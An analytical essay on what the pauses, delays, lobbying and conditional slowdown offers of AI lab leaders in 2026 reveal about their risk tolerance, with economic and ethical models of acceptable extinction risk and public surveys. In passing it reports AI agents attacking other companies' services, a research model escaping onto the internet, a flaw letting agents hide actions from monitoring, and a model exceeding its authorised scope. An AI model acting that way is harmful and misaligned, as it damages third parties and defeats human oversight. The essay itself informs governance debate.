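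Claude's delay may have had other causes. Before ChatGPT came out in November 2022, nobody knew how many people wanted a chatbot, so Anthropic may have thought it was giving up very little. As a young company, it might also have struggled to serve millions of users, or feared embarrassment if its chatbot talked nonsense. Only the loss that its leaders expected at the time is evidence of how much they were willing to give up, even though the delay looks very expensive in hindsight. The delay also did not bind them to hold back later models. Some observers had come to think that Anthropic was committed to staying behind the frontier, and they were surprised by Claude 3's benchmark results in 2024.

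### How far a pause should change an observer's mind

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief in light of evidence, can show roughly how much a pause reveals about a leader's caution. In this invented example, 100 of 200 leaders are cautious, so an observer who knows nothing else about a leader gives a 50% chance that the leader is cautious. Each leader's AI system then breaks into another company, and the press finds out. Ninety of the cautious leaders pause training, but so do 70 of the others, because they fear lawsuits and regulators. Of the 160 who pause, 90 are cautious, so seeing a leader pause raises the observer's estimate only from 50% to 56%.

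Voluntary, expensive delays are rarer. If 40 of the cautious leaders and five of the incautious ones would choose such a delay, then 40 of the 45 who delay (89%) are cautious. A cautious leader is eight times as likely as an incautious one to delay this way, but only about 1.3 times as likely to pause after a breach.

| What the observer sees | Chance of seeing it if the leader is cautious | Chance if not | Belief that the leader is cautious, starting from 50% |
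|---|---|---|---|
| A pause after a public breach | 0.9 | 0.7 | 56% |
| No pause after a public breach | 0.1 | 0.3 | 25% |
| An unforced, expensive delay | 0.4 | 0.05 | 89% |
| No unforced delay | 0.6 | 0.95 | 39% |
| An expensive delay that also helps the business | 0.4 | 0.2 | 67% |

Carrying on after a breach reveals more about a leader's risk tolerance than pausing does. A second pause after a second breach would raise the 56% only to 62%. The increase would be smaller if both pauses had the same cause, such as pressure from one regulator.

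A delay may also reflect a high estimate of the risk more than a low tolerance for it. A leader who is as worried as one who delays, but thinks six more weeks of work would achieve nothing, has no reason to delay.

### The pauses and delays of 2026

The table lists seven occasions in 2026 when a lab stopped or postponed something, and its last column is inference. Most of the details on OpenAI come from its announcement, *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), and from Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Resumes Advanced AI Training Following Security Strengthenings*. Those on Anthropic come from *The Deferral Trap*, from the Associated Press story that WPXI ran as *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, and from Anthropic's August post *Improving our alignment and security efforts*. ETV Bharat reported Meta's delay, and Reuters,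 citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reported that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra.

| Company and date | What stopped, and for how long | Cost | Trigger | Other possible motives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 7 April | General release of Claude Mythos Preview; about nine weeks until a similar model went on sale | By Amodei's account, much of a lead of several months | The model's skill at cyberattacks | Liability for hacks; prestige |
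| OpenAI, announced 18 August | Reinforcement learning on its latest models for deployment, for two weeks; its largest planned run, for longer | "Great cost and delays"; about 20% more computing for monitored work | The attack on Hugging Face; signs that Astra had critical cyber capabilities | Liability; regulators; basic security |
| Anthropic, announced 31 August | Outside cyber evaluations; riskier training environments, for several weeks | Lost testing and training time | Followed break-ins by its own models during tests | Liability; regulators; basic security |
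| Meta, reported in mid-September | Release of a Muse model | A later launch | Safety and security concerns, according to Zuckerberg | An unfinished product; an argument against regulation |
| OpenAI, 20 September to 1 October | Reinforcement learning and internal use of its frontier models, for 11 days | Lost training time | A research model reached the internet | Liability; regulators; basic security |
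| OpenAI, reported 28 September | The planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Lost sales | The model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in tests | An unreliable product |
| Anthropic, announced 30 November | Initial training of its next model, for at least six weeks | Lost time; staff moved to safety work | No incident, according to Amodei | Protecting trade secrets; a missed schedule |

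OpenAI's August pause is much like the first row of the invented example. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that the company's agents had attacked Hugging Face and four other services, and almost any company would stop a system that was breaking into other people's computers. The pause was also narrower than the headlines suggested, because smaller training runs and work on customer products continued. The Indian Express' *Should frontier AI development slow down?* reports that OpenAI then began offering Astra to a limited number of users. The same article says the largest run was still on hold in mid-September, but OpenAI's *Path to Astra* says it restarted on 28 August.

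The measures that outlast the pause are more revealing. OpenAI now monitors its strongest models as they use tools, and its staff are expected to stop the work if they cannot rule out a serious breach within 30 minutes of an alert. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) repeats the company's estimate that this monitoring adds 20% to the computing being monitored. In CSET's terms, this is an installment cost, which OpenAI must keep paying after the news coverage ends. Outsiders would still need a way to learn whether the monitoring continues.

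A research model escaped on to the internet in September, within weeks of these changes. The escape is stronger evidence of how well OpenAI had repaired its systems than of how much risk its leaders would knowingly accept. During the second pause, the company had teams of agents attack its defences, and they found unknown flaws that let them escape. OpenAI says it fixed these before it resumed training on 1 October. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that the company disclosed the restart on 23 October, so for three weeks outsiders could have believed that training was still on hold. METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that evaluate AI safety, had separately found weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, including one that would have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them that it had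 patched every flaw affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes.

OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra is better evidence of caution than either training pause, because the company found the problem in its own tests rather than in an attack it had to explain. But customers do not want a model that exceeds its instructions, so a leader unconcerned about catastrophic risk might have shelved it too.

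Anthropic's August measures deserve the same modest weight as OpenAI's because they also followed break-ins. Meta's delay is harder to judge. Zuckerberg mentioned it while suggesting that the industry did not need a general slowdown, so he had a reason to present it as proof that a company can restrain itself. An outsider would need to know the original launch date and what Meta changed before counting the delay in his favour.

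Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview in April, though no public breach had forced it to. According to *The Deferral Trap*, the company published a 244-page document on the model's abilities and risks, and gave access only to selected technology partners, who could use the model to find and repair flaws before attackers had anything comparable. Withholding the model was a real sacrifice if Amodei is right about the lost lead, but it also brought Anthropic a great deal of attention. Delaying a release protects the public from people who would misuse a model, but it does little about loss of control inside the company, where staff can keep using the model to build its successor.

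The US Commerce Department lifted government restrictions on two other Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, on 30 June, according to Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026). Such restrictions can't be used to judge Anthropic's risk tolerance, because cautious and reckless companies alike have to obey them.

### Anthropic's six weeks

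Of the seven, Anthropic's November delay comes closest to being both unforced and a significant sacrifice. Amodei said that no security incident had prompted the delay, and that the company would extend it if it was not satisfied by January. He called six weeks substantial because American labs are rarely more than a few months apart. If Anthropic led by three months, the delay would use up half its lead.

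Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that the company had also already moved dozens of technical employees, mostly from the teams that train and run its models, to alignment, security and monitoring. It was moving more than 100 others, including senior technical leaders. One critic on X accused Anthropic of missing its schedule and presenting the result as "heroic moral restraint". Falling behind could explain the six-week delay, but a company that had only fallen behind would not normally take so many engineers off work on new models.

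Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), an article very hostile to Anthropic, includes the critic's post but makes a better point itself. It notes that Anthropic had already told investors in the October prospectus that it was postponing the training of a new model by more than a month to protect its model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, from theft. A company would want to guard its weights whatever its leaders thought about extinction, since a thief could copy its main product. Mathur likewise reports that Anthropic's secure computing clusters are partly meant to protect its trade secrets.

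The prospectus also counts slightly in Anthropic's favour, because Anthropic used it to disclose the delay before investors bought shares, when a lower price would have hurt both the company and the founders who were selling. The shares rose 15.9% on the day of Amodei's announcement, according to WPXI, but this doesn't show that the delay cost nothing, since investors had known about most of it for a month and other news could have moved the price. An observer who takes the commercial explanations seriously might use the last row of the invented table and end up nearer to 67% than to 89%.

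Anthropic's releases in the same months suggest less caution. Freedom Bunker reports that the company launched Claude Opus 5.5 ten days after Amodei called for a slower pace, and released its most powerful models so far on 9 November, though it restricted one of these to vetted organisations. Dianne Penn, an Anthropic product executive, told CNBC, "We called for pacing, not pausing". METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to WPXI. These facts are compatible with a sincere wish to slow down, but they show that the six-week delay affected a schedule that had become much faster.

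Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, although Hassabis had welcomed Amodei's essay. This is weak evidence against him, because most cautious leaders in the invented example never make an unforced delay, and because Hassabis may not make the final decision on what Google launches.

### Offers to slow down if others do

Anthropic committed itself unilaterally to only one of the three steps in Amodei's September essay, which was admitting outside evaluators. Limits on the rate of progress would depend on other labs and on governments. They would also be mild, because Amodei wrote that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress".

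The other leaders' replies committed them to even less. Altman promised to match the evaluators, and the next day wrote that OpenAI did not need to wait for an antitrust exemption or a new law to begin work on safety standards. Amodei had argued that some kinds of coordination would need government support for legal reasons, so Altman's position was less conditional on this point. Hassabis said the essay pointed "towards the right path forward" but that the details still needed work, according to Yeni Şafak's *Top AI leaders back Amodei’s call to slow frontier development*. Musk wrote only "Dario is right", naming no policy. Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* notes that neither he nor Altman endorsed the whole plan. Anthropic was also paying Musk's company for data-centre capacity, as International Business Times Australia's *Rivals Sam Altman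 and Elon Musk Rally Behind Dario Amodei's Call* reports.

Altman may also have given up very little by deciding not to list OpenAI in 2026. According to the same article, the company's chief financial officer had told staff the month before that a listing could come as early as 2027.

According to Freedom Bunker's summary, Zuckerberg told the labs to police themselves without asking anyone's permission or forming a cartel. Taken seriously, this is a demanding standard, because a lab that should act alone cannot use its rivals' progress as a reason to continue. Meta does not hold itself to this standard, because its own safety framework makes allowances for what competitors have already released.

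Lab leaders had supported the idea of a slowdown before September, but the Future of Life Institute called those endorsements heavily conditioned. A conditional offer can still be informative. In the earlier model, suppose a leader puts the risk at 25% whether or not their own company builds, and at 5% if every company stops. Building alongside everyone else is worth 0.75 × (1 + *b*) to them and a universal stop is worth 0.95, so they prefer the stop only if *b* is below about 0.27. If they keep building while competitors do, but sincerely offer to stop if competitors stop, *b* must lie between 0 and about 0.27. The true ceiling is lower, because a universal stop would also delay the benefits that other labs might bring. A sincere offer therefore rules out a leader who would risk catastrophe for a very large prize, which neither a p(doom) figure nor the decision to build can do.

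The word "sincerely" matters because a leader risks little by making an offer that nobody is likely to accept. Suppose a slowdown would cost a lab $50 billion, but its leader sees only a 2% chance that the others will agree. The expected cost is $1 billion, which the leader might recover in goodwill. Amodei's conditions looked hard to meet. President Trump dismissed the idea, saying that "whoever wins AI, wins". Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* recounts that the Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, called it an attempt to curb China's AI development. Amodei himself doubted that governments could move quickly. In June, his *Policy on the AI Exponential* had compared political institutions to Treebeard, the talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a whole day to say hello.

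In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) accepts that Amodei's concern may be genuine but notes that Anthropic was ahead of its rivals when he called for a slowdown, and was preparing a share sale in which it boasted of a $30 trillion market. Anthropic's lead makes his offer ambiguous, because a leading lab has the most to lose by slowing down alone, but a limit that binds every lab could keep the leader in front.

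### What Amodei would do alone

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) says Anthropic will voluntarily wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it for research aimed at making future models more capable. He asks Congress to require a similar but longer wait of 60 to 90 days from every lab, which a qualified agency could extend.

Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, harshly criticizes the shorter wait. He had earlier compared AI development to driving at 90 km/h through thick fog near the Grand Canyon, and took Amodei to be proposing 50 km/h when the driver needed to stop. He now writes that the proposed speed is more like 85 km/h. He assumes that six more generations of Claude would bring AI to the point where Anthropic can no longer stop it, so waits of 14 days each would total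 84 days.

Under the proposed law, six waits of 60 to 90 days would add up to 12 to 18 months. Amodei wrote in September that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger. By that reasoning, the delay he wants for everyone might be enough, but the one he has adopted alone is far too short. The totals for both delays are overestimates, because researchers could keep working with older models during a wait.

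Amodei attributes roughly the gap between 14 days and 60 to 90 to competition. His explanation is plausible, since a 90-day wait could use up a three-month lead, while a 14-day wait would use up less than a sixth of it. Häggström rejects it on principle, arguing that anyone on course to destroy the world should take every chance to delay, whatever their rivals do. He takes a side in a debate over whether labs should "Stop Unilaterally and Raise Awareness". Scott Alexander has argued against this policy, and Zvi Mowshowitz and Vitalik Buterin have defended it against his objections.

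Amodei calls a full pause "both infeasible and undesirable". He had given CBS two reasons, authoritarian rivals and lost benefits, and he now adds a belief that developers can build AI safely. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi wants him to answer Alexander's question of whether an indefinite pause would be desirable if it included everyone who matters. His answer would help to separate these reasons. If Amodei said yes, fear of rivals would be his main reason for opposing a pause. If he said no, competitors would be a secondary concern, and Anthropic would be building because of what it hopes to gain or because it thinks the risk is manageable.

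Amodei says that if Anthropic came to believe it could not build AI safely, "we would stop". OpenAI similarly promises to slow or stop whenever proceeding would pose "an unacceptable safety risk". Both promises constrain the leaders only loosely, because the companies decide what counts as safe or unacceptable. thezvi objects that Amodei does not explain why he thinks Anthropic would notice in time.

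A leader could make a conditional offer much harder to back out of by naming the labs that must agree, the deadline for agreeing and the exact work that will stop. They could also say what the company will do if only some of the labs accept. At present, each lab can call for a slowdown and later say that the others did not do enough. Another obstacle, according to the employees' statement Pacing the Frontier, is that nobody yet has the tools to pace the whole frontier deliberately. John Schulman, a signatory and chief scientist at the AI company Thinking Machines, commented that labs could begin designing the mechanisms without waiting for the government. A lab could not recover money spent on that work, so one that hoped the condition would never be met would have little reason to spend it.

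Outside evaluators would help show whether a lab was keeping such a promise, but thezvi reports that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI is giving them the full employee-like access it announced, partly because of the intellectual property they would see.

A lab that acts first may also change what its rivals do. *Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics* (2023) describes safe development as a collective action problem, in which even well-intentioned companies may be unable to adopt better practices alone, and suggests that signals can help through positive feedback. Altman's quick promise to match Anthropic's evaluators fits that description. Amodei says he encourages the effect by asking recruits who chose Anthropic for some responsible practice to tell the companies they turned down, and that those companies then take more interest in it. If he is right, though, responsible practices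 also attract staff, which offsets part of the burden of adopting them and makes them easier for a less sincere company to imitate. thezvi adds that applicants may praise a practice only because they want to fit in.

### Lobbying as conduct

A company's lobbying is a useful check on its leader's general calls for regulation, because a bill contains specific duties. The evidence is strongest when a bill has a real chance of passing and would burden the company at least as much as its competitors.

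Anthropic's public position on mandatory testing has changed. ControlAI criticised the company for lobbying against the tests and audits in California's 2024 safety bill. In November 2026 Amodei asked Congress for mandatory testing and auditing, with powers to block the release of dangerous models. He may have become more worried, as he says. But the Californian bill could soon have become law, whereas in 2026 the president publicly opposed slowing down, so Anthropic was less likely to have to obey the strict federal law it was asking for.

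Some of Amodei's positions are easier to credit because they go against Anthropic's commercial interest. He says that states should be free to go further than a federal law in most areas, and that complying with AI legislation should not protect a company from being sued for the harm it causes. An AI company would benefit from a single weak national standard and from protection against lawsuits. He also names three bills on AI chips that he wants Congress to pass, as part of his case for restraining China. His support for these bills is weak evidence about his risk tolerance, because most of the burden would fall on chipmakers and Chinese labs.

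Critics see self-interest even in the stricter proposals. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video company, argues that rules for labs that can afford "armies of lawyers" would let the incumbents write the law and shut others out. That criticism is harder to apply to the proposed waiting period, which would cover the most capable new models. It would hold back whichever lab was ahead, so it would help Anthropic only if Anthropic expected to be behind.

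A company can also support a law without embracing its purpose. thezvi complains that Anthropic wrote one framework to comply with SB 53, California's transparency law, but treats its separate Responsible Scaling Policy as the real one.

OpenAI's conduct matches its words less closely. In September 2026 Altman welcomed "a federal framework that sets consistent safety requirements", but OpenAI had opposed SB 53. The two positions are compatible if he wants national rules to replace state ones, and "consistent" could mean that. A better test of his support would be whether he would accept a federal law as strict as SB 53.

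Google opposed the 2024 California bill, and Hassabis now links Amodei's proposals to Google DeepMind's call for an industry-wide standards body. Such a body could be strict or weak, depending on who ran it and whether it could stop a release. Meta also opposed the bill, and Zuckerberg's advice that labs police themselves is at least consistent with that. His consistency shows that he dislikes regulation, but not how much risk of catastrophe he would tolerate.

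Musk's support for the 2024 bill stands out because the bill would also have applied to xAI. But xAI was then a newer company trying to catch up with OpenAI and Google, and it might have gained from anything that slowed them down. The amendments a company requests in private would often be better evidence of its motives than its endorsements, because they show which duties it was trying to avoid.

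## How much risk economists, ethicists and the public would accept

Calling a leader's risk tolerance high means comparing it with some standard, and critics of the labs don't always say which one. Economists ask what chance of extinction the benefits of AI would justify, while ethicists ask whether anyone may impose that risk on people who haven't agreed to it. Regulators have long set limits on the risk of accidents in nuclear power and aviation, and pollsters have begun to ask the public about AI. The answers range from one in a billion to 97%, so the same leader can seem reckless or timid depending on the standard.

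### Jones's rule for when to stop

*The A.I. Dilemma* (Jones, 2023) treats AI as a trade-off between safety and economic growth. Jones, an economist at Stanford, imagines an AI that makes consumption per person grow at a yearly rate *g* but has a chance *d* of killing everyone in each year it runs. Society can switch it off at any point and keep the standard of living it has reached.

Each further year of running the AI brings growth of *g* and a chance *d* of losing everything. To compare the two, Jones measures the value of a year of life, *v*, in years of consumption. Continuing is worthwhile while *d* × *v* is less than *g*, so society should stop when

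*v* = *g* / *d*.

Jones values a year of life in the United States at around $250,000 and puts average consumption at around $40,000 a year, so *v* starts at about 6. It rises as people get richer, because they have more to lose and gain less from each extra dollar. If *g* is 10% and *d* is 1%, society should stop when *v* reaches 10.

The time that takes depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value, which economists measure with the coefficient of relative risk aversion. At a coefficient of 1, known as logarithmic utility, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of wellbeing. Then *v* is 6 plus the natural logarithm of consumption relative to today's level, and it reaches 10 when consumption is about 55 (*e*⁴) times today's. At 10% growth this takes 40 years, and the chance of extinction over that period is 1 − *e*^(−0.01 × 40), or about 33%.

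At a coefficient of 2, extra consumption loses its value much faster, and *v* equals 7*c* − 1, where *c* is consumption relative to today's. *v* reaches 10 when consumption is only 1.57 times today's. Society gets there in about 4.5 years and runs a 4% chance of extinction over that time. The growth rate and the yearly risk are the same as before, so the difference comes entirely from the lower value of extra consumption.

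The rule is just as sensitive to *d*, the yearly risk. If *d* is 2%, *g*/*d* is 5, which is below 6, so society should never switch the AI on, even with logarithmic utility. The threshold is a *d* of about 1.7%. Jones says his two values for *d* are "completely made up", and nobody can measure the risk from AI precisely enough to tell 1% from 2%.

### Longer lives change the answer

Jones's second model replaces the yearly risk with a single gamble. Society decides once whether to adopt AI, and if the gamble fails, everyone dies immediately. The table gives the highest chance of extinction that would still make adoption worthwhile. "Unlimited consumption" is the case in which AI immediately makes everyone infinitely rich.

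| Relative risk aversion | 10% growth, same lifespans | 10% growth, death rate halved | Unlimited consumption, same lifespans | Unlimited consumption, death rate halved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 57.2% | 93.4% | 95.1% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29.0% | 7.1% | 30.4% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% | 26.9% |

Even infinite wealth justifies a risk of only 7.1% at most, because the model caps wellbeing. At a coefficient of 2, a person's wellbeing is 6 today and cannot exceed 7, however much they consume. Risking 6 to reach 7 makes sense only if the chance of losing is below one in seven. Ordinary growth of 2% a year would deliver part of the gain anyway, which halves the limit to 7.1%.

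That ceiling doesn't apply to extra years of life. If AI halves the death rate, life expectancy in the model doubles from 100 to 200 years, and the acceptable risk rises to more than a quarter.

Amodei's old range of 10 to 25% is therefore far too high for a society with a coefficient of 2 or 3 if AI only makes people richer. If AI also doubles lifespans, the whole range falls below the acceptable limit. The prospect of curing disease thus supports his case more than any forecast of growth could. The comparison is rough because his range included catastrophes short of extinction. Jones also compares a world that adopts AI with one that never does, whereas a single lab can decide only whether to take part.

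### What Jones leaves out

Jones assumes that everyone's consumption grows at the same rate, but he shows that people at different incomes would disagree about the gamble. At a coefficient of 2, *v* is 2.5 for someone who consumes half the average and 13 for someone who consumes twice the average. When *g*/*d* is 10, the poorer person would want to keep the AI running and the richer one to switch it off.

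By that logic, the heads of AI companies, who are very rich, should be among the most cautious people. In *At what point do we decide AI's risks outweigh its promise?*, an article from SIEPR, the Stanford institute where he is a fellow, Jones suggests why they may not be. He says entrepreneurs who are very tolerant of risk "may not have the average person's risk tolerance". A rich leader may also think the danger is small, fear rivals, or want something money can't buy, such as fame or a cure for ageing.

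The model counts future generations but gives them less weight the further away they are. If lifespans stay the same, discounting them less lowers the risk society would accept. With unlimited consumption and a coefficient of 2, the acceptable risk falls from 7.1% to 3.1%. If AI halves the death rate, however, discounting them less raises the acceptable risk from 30.4% to 91.2%, because everyone born later would live longer too.

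The most important omission from Jones's model, for judging a leader, is the option to wait. Jones acknowledges that it may be best to delay AI until researchers have made it safer, and to apply calculations like his only once the risk stops falling. *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’* (Houlden, 2024) extended the model to include pauses. Houlden added a correction in August 2025 because a coding error had hidden cases where some pause was best.

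Jones also treats a 10% chance that everyone dies as being as bad as the certain death of 10% of the population, since each person's chance of dying is the same in both cases. He notes that many people feel extinction is worse, a view that would lower the limits in the table.

### What society should spend on reducing the risk

In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, Jones (2025) later asked what society should do if AI is coming regardless. US agencies value a life at around $10 million in safety policy, so removing a 1% chance of death is worth about $100,000 per person, which is more than a year's GDP per head. Jones builds a model on this calculation, starting from a 1% chance of extinction over the next decade. The model assumes that spending can remove at most half of that risk, and that spending a full year's GDP would remove a quarter of it.

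On these assumptions, the best level of spending is 15.8% of GDP a year for ten years, which would reduce the risk from 1% to 0.67%. Jones then ran 10 million simulations with other values. The best level averaged 8.1% of GDP, but in a third of the runs it was zero, because the risk was tiny or money did little to reduce it. All these figures leave out the welfare of people not yet born. Including a future generation the size of today's population raises the best level from 15.8% to 29.5%.

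Faster growth from AI strengthens the case for spending to reduce its risks, because people have more to lose. *The Economics of p(doom)* (Growiec and Prettner, 2025) finds that a planner acting for everyone's benefit would give up a substantial share of consumption to remove even a risk that looks almost negligible.

These results suggest that leaders who give a high risk estimate can also be judged by how much they want spent on lowering the risk. A leader who says money can't reduce the risk much has a reason to spend little, but can then hardly claim that their company's safety research makes the world safer. Jones's percentages describe what a whole society should spend, so they can't serve as a target for one company's budget.

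### Risking other people's lives

Jones adds up everyone's gains and losses as if one person were choosing for all. In *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, the mathematician Häggström (2025) asks what entitles anybody to make that choice. He imagines a taxi driver who offers to save five minutes by jumping the gap in an opening bridge, at a 1% risk of killing the passenger and two members of their family. Any sane passenger would say no. Häggström compares the driver with Altman, who was then deciding whether to release GPT-5.

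Häggström concedes that the cases differ. Nobody knows the probability for AI, and a new model could do far more good than saving five minutes. But eight billion lives are at stake instead of four, and the driver, unlike Altman, asked. He concludes that Altman has an even stronger duty of restraint than the driver.

He would not object to a model with a one in 10³⁰ chance of ending civilisation, since crossing the street is probably more dangerous to the world. At one in a million, the expected toll is 8,000 deaths, which he calls "an awful lot of corpses to build a single technical product on". He hesitates to rely on that calculation alone, because multiplying tiny probabilities by vast losses can lead to absurd conclusions.

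Lab leaders avoid saying how much extinction risk they would accept from continued AI development, but the computer scientist Scott Aaronson has given a number. He calls the highest risk a person would accept their "Faust parameter", and puts his own at 2% because AI might save humanity from other dangers. Häggström won't state his own, but says it is far below the current risk, which he judges to be in double digits.

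Häggström also warns against applying such a figure to each new model separately. If every release carried a 2% risk, the chance of surviving 35 of them would be 0.98³⁵, or just under half. A company that judges only its next model can therefore take all the risk Aaronson would accept in a single release, and each of its competitors can do the same.

Consent is harder to apply to AI than to a taxi ride. A patient can refuse medical treatment, but if each of eight billion people could refuse AI, one objection would stop it. The same rule would have stopped most large engineering projects. If the majority decides, some people bear a risk they rejected. Häggström therefore asks for democratic rather than individual consent, from voters who understand the danger.

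The closest precedent he finds is the first nuclear test, in July 1945, which also went ahead without anyone asking the public. Physicists on the Manhattan Project had considered whether the explosion might ignite the atmosphere and end life on Earth, and thought it very unlikely. The technical report he quotes, dated 1946, still called further work "highly desirable".

### The deaths that delay would cause

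The best argument against Häggström is that about 170,000 people die every day, and a safe superintelligence might cure most of what kills them. Bostrom (2026), a philosopher whose earlier work did much to draw attention to extinction risk, makes this argument in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*. He rejects the common comparison of AI development with Russian roulette and prefers the example of a patient with severe heart disease. Surgery might kill the patient this week, but without it the disease will do so before long.

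His simplest model compares life expectancies. People alive today have about 40 years left on average. If superintelligence kept everybody as healthy as a 20-year-old, they would have about 1,400. If launching it has a chance *x* of killing everyone, the launch raises life expectancy when (1 − *x*) × 1,400 is greater than 40, which holds for any *x* below 97%.

That figure depends almost entirely on the 1,400 years. If superintelligence added only 20 years, the limit would fall to 33%. Averages also hide differences between people. For the same 20 years, someone with five years left to live would gain from a launch at any risk below 80%, while someone with 70 years left would gain only if the risk were below about 22%. Bostrom recognises this conflict and argues that giving priority to the worst off favours an earlier launch, because the sick and the old can't wait. But the patient in his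 surgical analogy decides only for themselves, while a lab would impose the risk on everyone, including healthy children.

The 97% figure also assumes that the only options are launching now and never launching. When Bostrom adds the option of waiting while AI gets safer, waiting is often best, though usually for no more than a few years. He expects safety research to advance fastest once researchers have the finished system to study. For many of the parameter values he tries, the best course is to develop the system quickly and then pause for months or a few years before deploying it widely. He warns that a badly designed pause could do more harm than good, for example by moving the work to less careful developers.

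About 170,000 people die each day, or 62 million a year, which is 0.8% of the population. Even on the generous assumption that a safe superintelligence would prevent all those deaths from its first day, delaying it by a year would save lives on average if the delay cut the chance of extinction by more than about 0.8 percentage points. Amodei believes another year or two could greatly reduce the risk. If he is right, and the risk is anywhere near his old range, concern for people alive today is a reason to wait.

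Bostrom's models make waiting look more harmful than this. They assume that one person in 40 dies each year, which matches an average of 40 remaining years of life but is about three times the current death rate. Most people alive today will die decades from now, so fewer would die in the first years of a delay than he assumes.

Bostrom counts only the interests of people who already exist and leaves future generations for later work. This choice matters a great deal. Bostrom (2003) argued that a utilitarian who counts everyone who might ever live should accept a delay of more than 10 million years to cut extinction risk by one percentage point.

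Häggström replies in *Full speed ahead!* that many people care about what happens after they are gone, as well as about living long themselves. He doubts that the average person would accept even a 1% chance of dying in an AI catastrophe in 2030 for the prospect of living to 1,000, but he cites no survey to support this guess. His stronger objection is that Bostrom "says not a word about consent". A surgeon who operates without asking does wrong even if the operation is in the patient's interest. Häggström asks for agreement from a solid majority of the world's population before anyone builds superintelligence.

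### Comparisons with nuclear power and aviation

Regulated industries provide evidence of how much risk people let others impose on them. The computer scientist Stuart Russell often cites nuclear power. According to Koch, Russell argues that society accepts a one-in-a-million chance of a meltdown each year and might accept a one-in-100-million chance of extinction from AI, while some chief executives acknowledge a chance closer to one in ten. Russell wants developers to prove that the risk is below a fixed limit before they release a system.

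His numbers vary. *We could coexist with superintelligent AI. But we don’t understand the risks* (2025) quotes him putting the acceptable chance of a meltdown at one in ten million a year, and the acceptable chance of extinction at between one in 100 million and one in a billion. He concludes there that AI systems are "100,000 to a million times too dangerous to allow". Those multiples match a 10% risk if it is spread over time and compared with one in 100 million. Over a decade, 10% amounts to about 1% a year, which is a million times higher. Over a century, it is about 0.1% a year, or 100,000 times higher. A flat 10% would be ten million times higher.

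The time span alone can therefore change the comparison a hundredfold, and leaders rarely say which time span they mean. The number of machines also matters. If 400 reactors each have a one-in-a-million chance of a meltdown per year, the chance of at least one meltdown among them over 50 years is about 2%. A critic could compare the leaders' 10% with either one in a million or 2%, though both describe the same safety standard. The aviation limit of one in a billion is even harder to use because it applies to an hour of flight, and nobody has said what the equivalent of a flight-hour would be for a frontier model.

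The two kinds of number also rest on different evidence. Engineers can base an accident rate on tests and years of operation, while a chief executive's 10% is a personal judgement about something that has never happened and could happen only once. Axios notes that inside a lab the figure "can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty". An accident rate in a regulation is a target, and the actual rate can be much higher, as it was for the space shuttle.

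These problems prevent an exact measure of how far the leaders are from industrial norms, but they don't eliminate the gap. Even if a 10% estimate were a thousand times too high, there would still be a one in 10,000 risk of losing everyone, whereas a reactor accident or plane crash harms a limited number of people. Uncertainty is also a poor excuse for taking the risk, since regulators would not let a manufacturer sell a new plane if it could not say whether the plane had a 10% chance of crashing.

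A lab could answer that AI offers benefits no reactor can, and that the delay caused by a stricter limit would lead to deaths. It would then have to explain why it had departed from the norms of other industries. Stelling and colleagues found no such explanation in OpenAI's framework and scored it 0% on this point. Russell would not leave the matter to the companies, and told NDTV that governments should "set acceptable levels of risk for each type of consequence". Governments could then accept a higher risk of an accident that kills dozens than of one that kills everybody.

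### What surveys have asked the public

Surveys have asked people how likely they think a catastrophe is, how bad it would be, and whether it is right to build AI. These questions don't measure how much risk people would accept, though the answers are easy to mistake for that.

*25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) reports a poll of 3,008 registered US voters from 29 May to 3 June 2026. In the poll, 27% said that humanity was likely to go extinct because of AI, but only 6% of voters named AI as one of their two most important issues. More than nine in ten of those who expected extinction, or a quarter of all voters, did not put AI in their top two. The headline describes this as indifference, but people who expect to die of heart disease don't usually name it as a top political issue either. Some of these voters may be willing to run the risk, while others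 may feel powerless, think the danger is far off, or not fully believe their own answer.

Ratings of harm can mislead too. *Mapping Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) asked 1,100 people to rate things AI might do within ten years, with negative scores for bad outcomes. "Destroys humanity" averaged −43%, while "is misused by criminals" averaged −66%. Hardly anyone can think criminal misuse is worse than human extinction. Respondents probably let how likely an outcome seemed affect their ratings, since on average they expected criminals to misuse AI but did not expect AI to destroy humanity.

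The questions in a US survey from July 2026 came closer to a trade-off (University of Wisconsin–Madison, 2026). Of the respondents, 49.5% disagreed that creating AI would be wrong regardless of the potential benefits, and 35.6% agreed that not creating it would be irresponsible given those benefits. The second group shares Bostrom's view that holding back has a moral downside. But neither question mentioned a chance of catastrophe, and "AI" could mean a chatbot or a superintelligence, so someone could welcome a tool that reads X-rays and still refuse a one in 10,000 chance of extinction.

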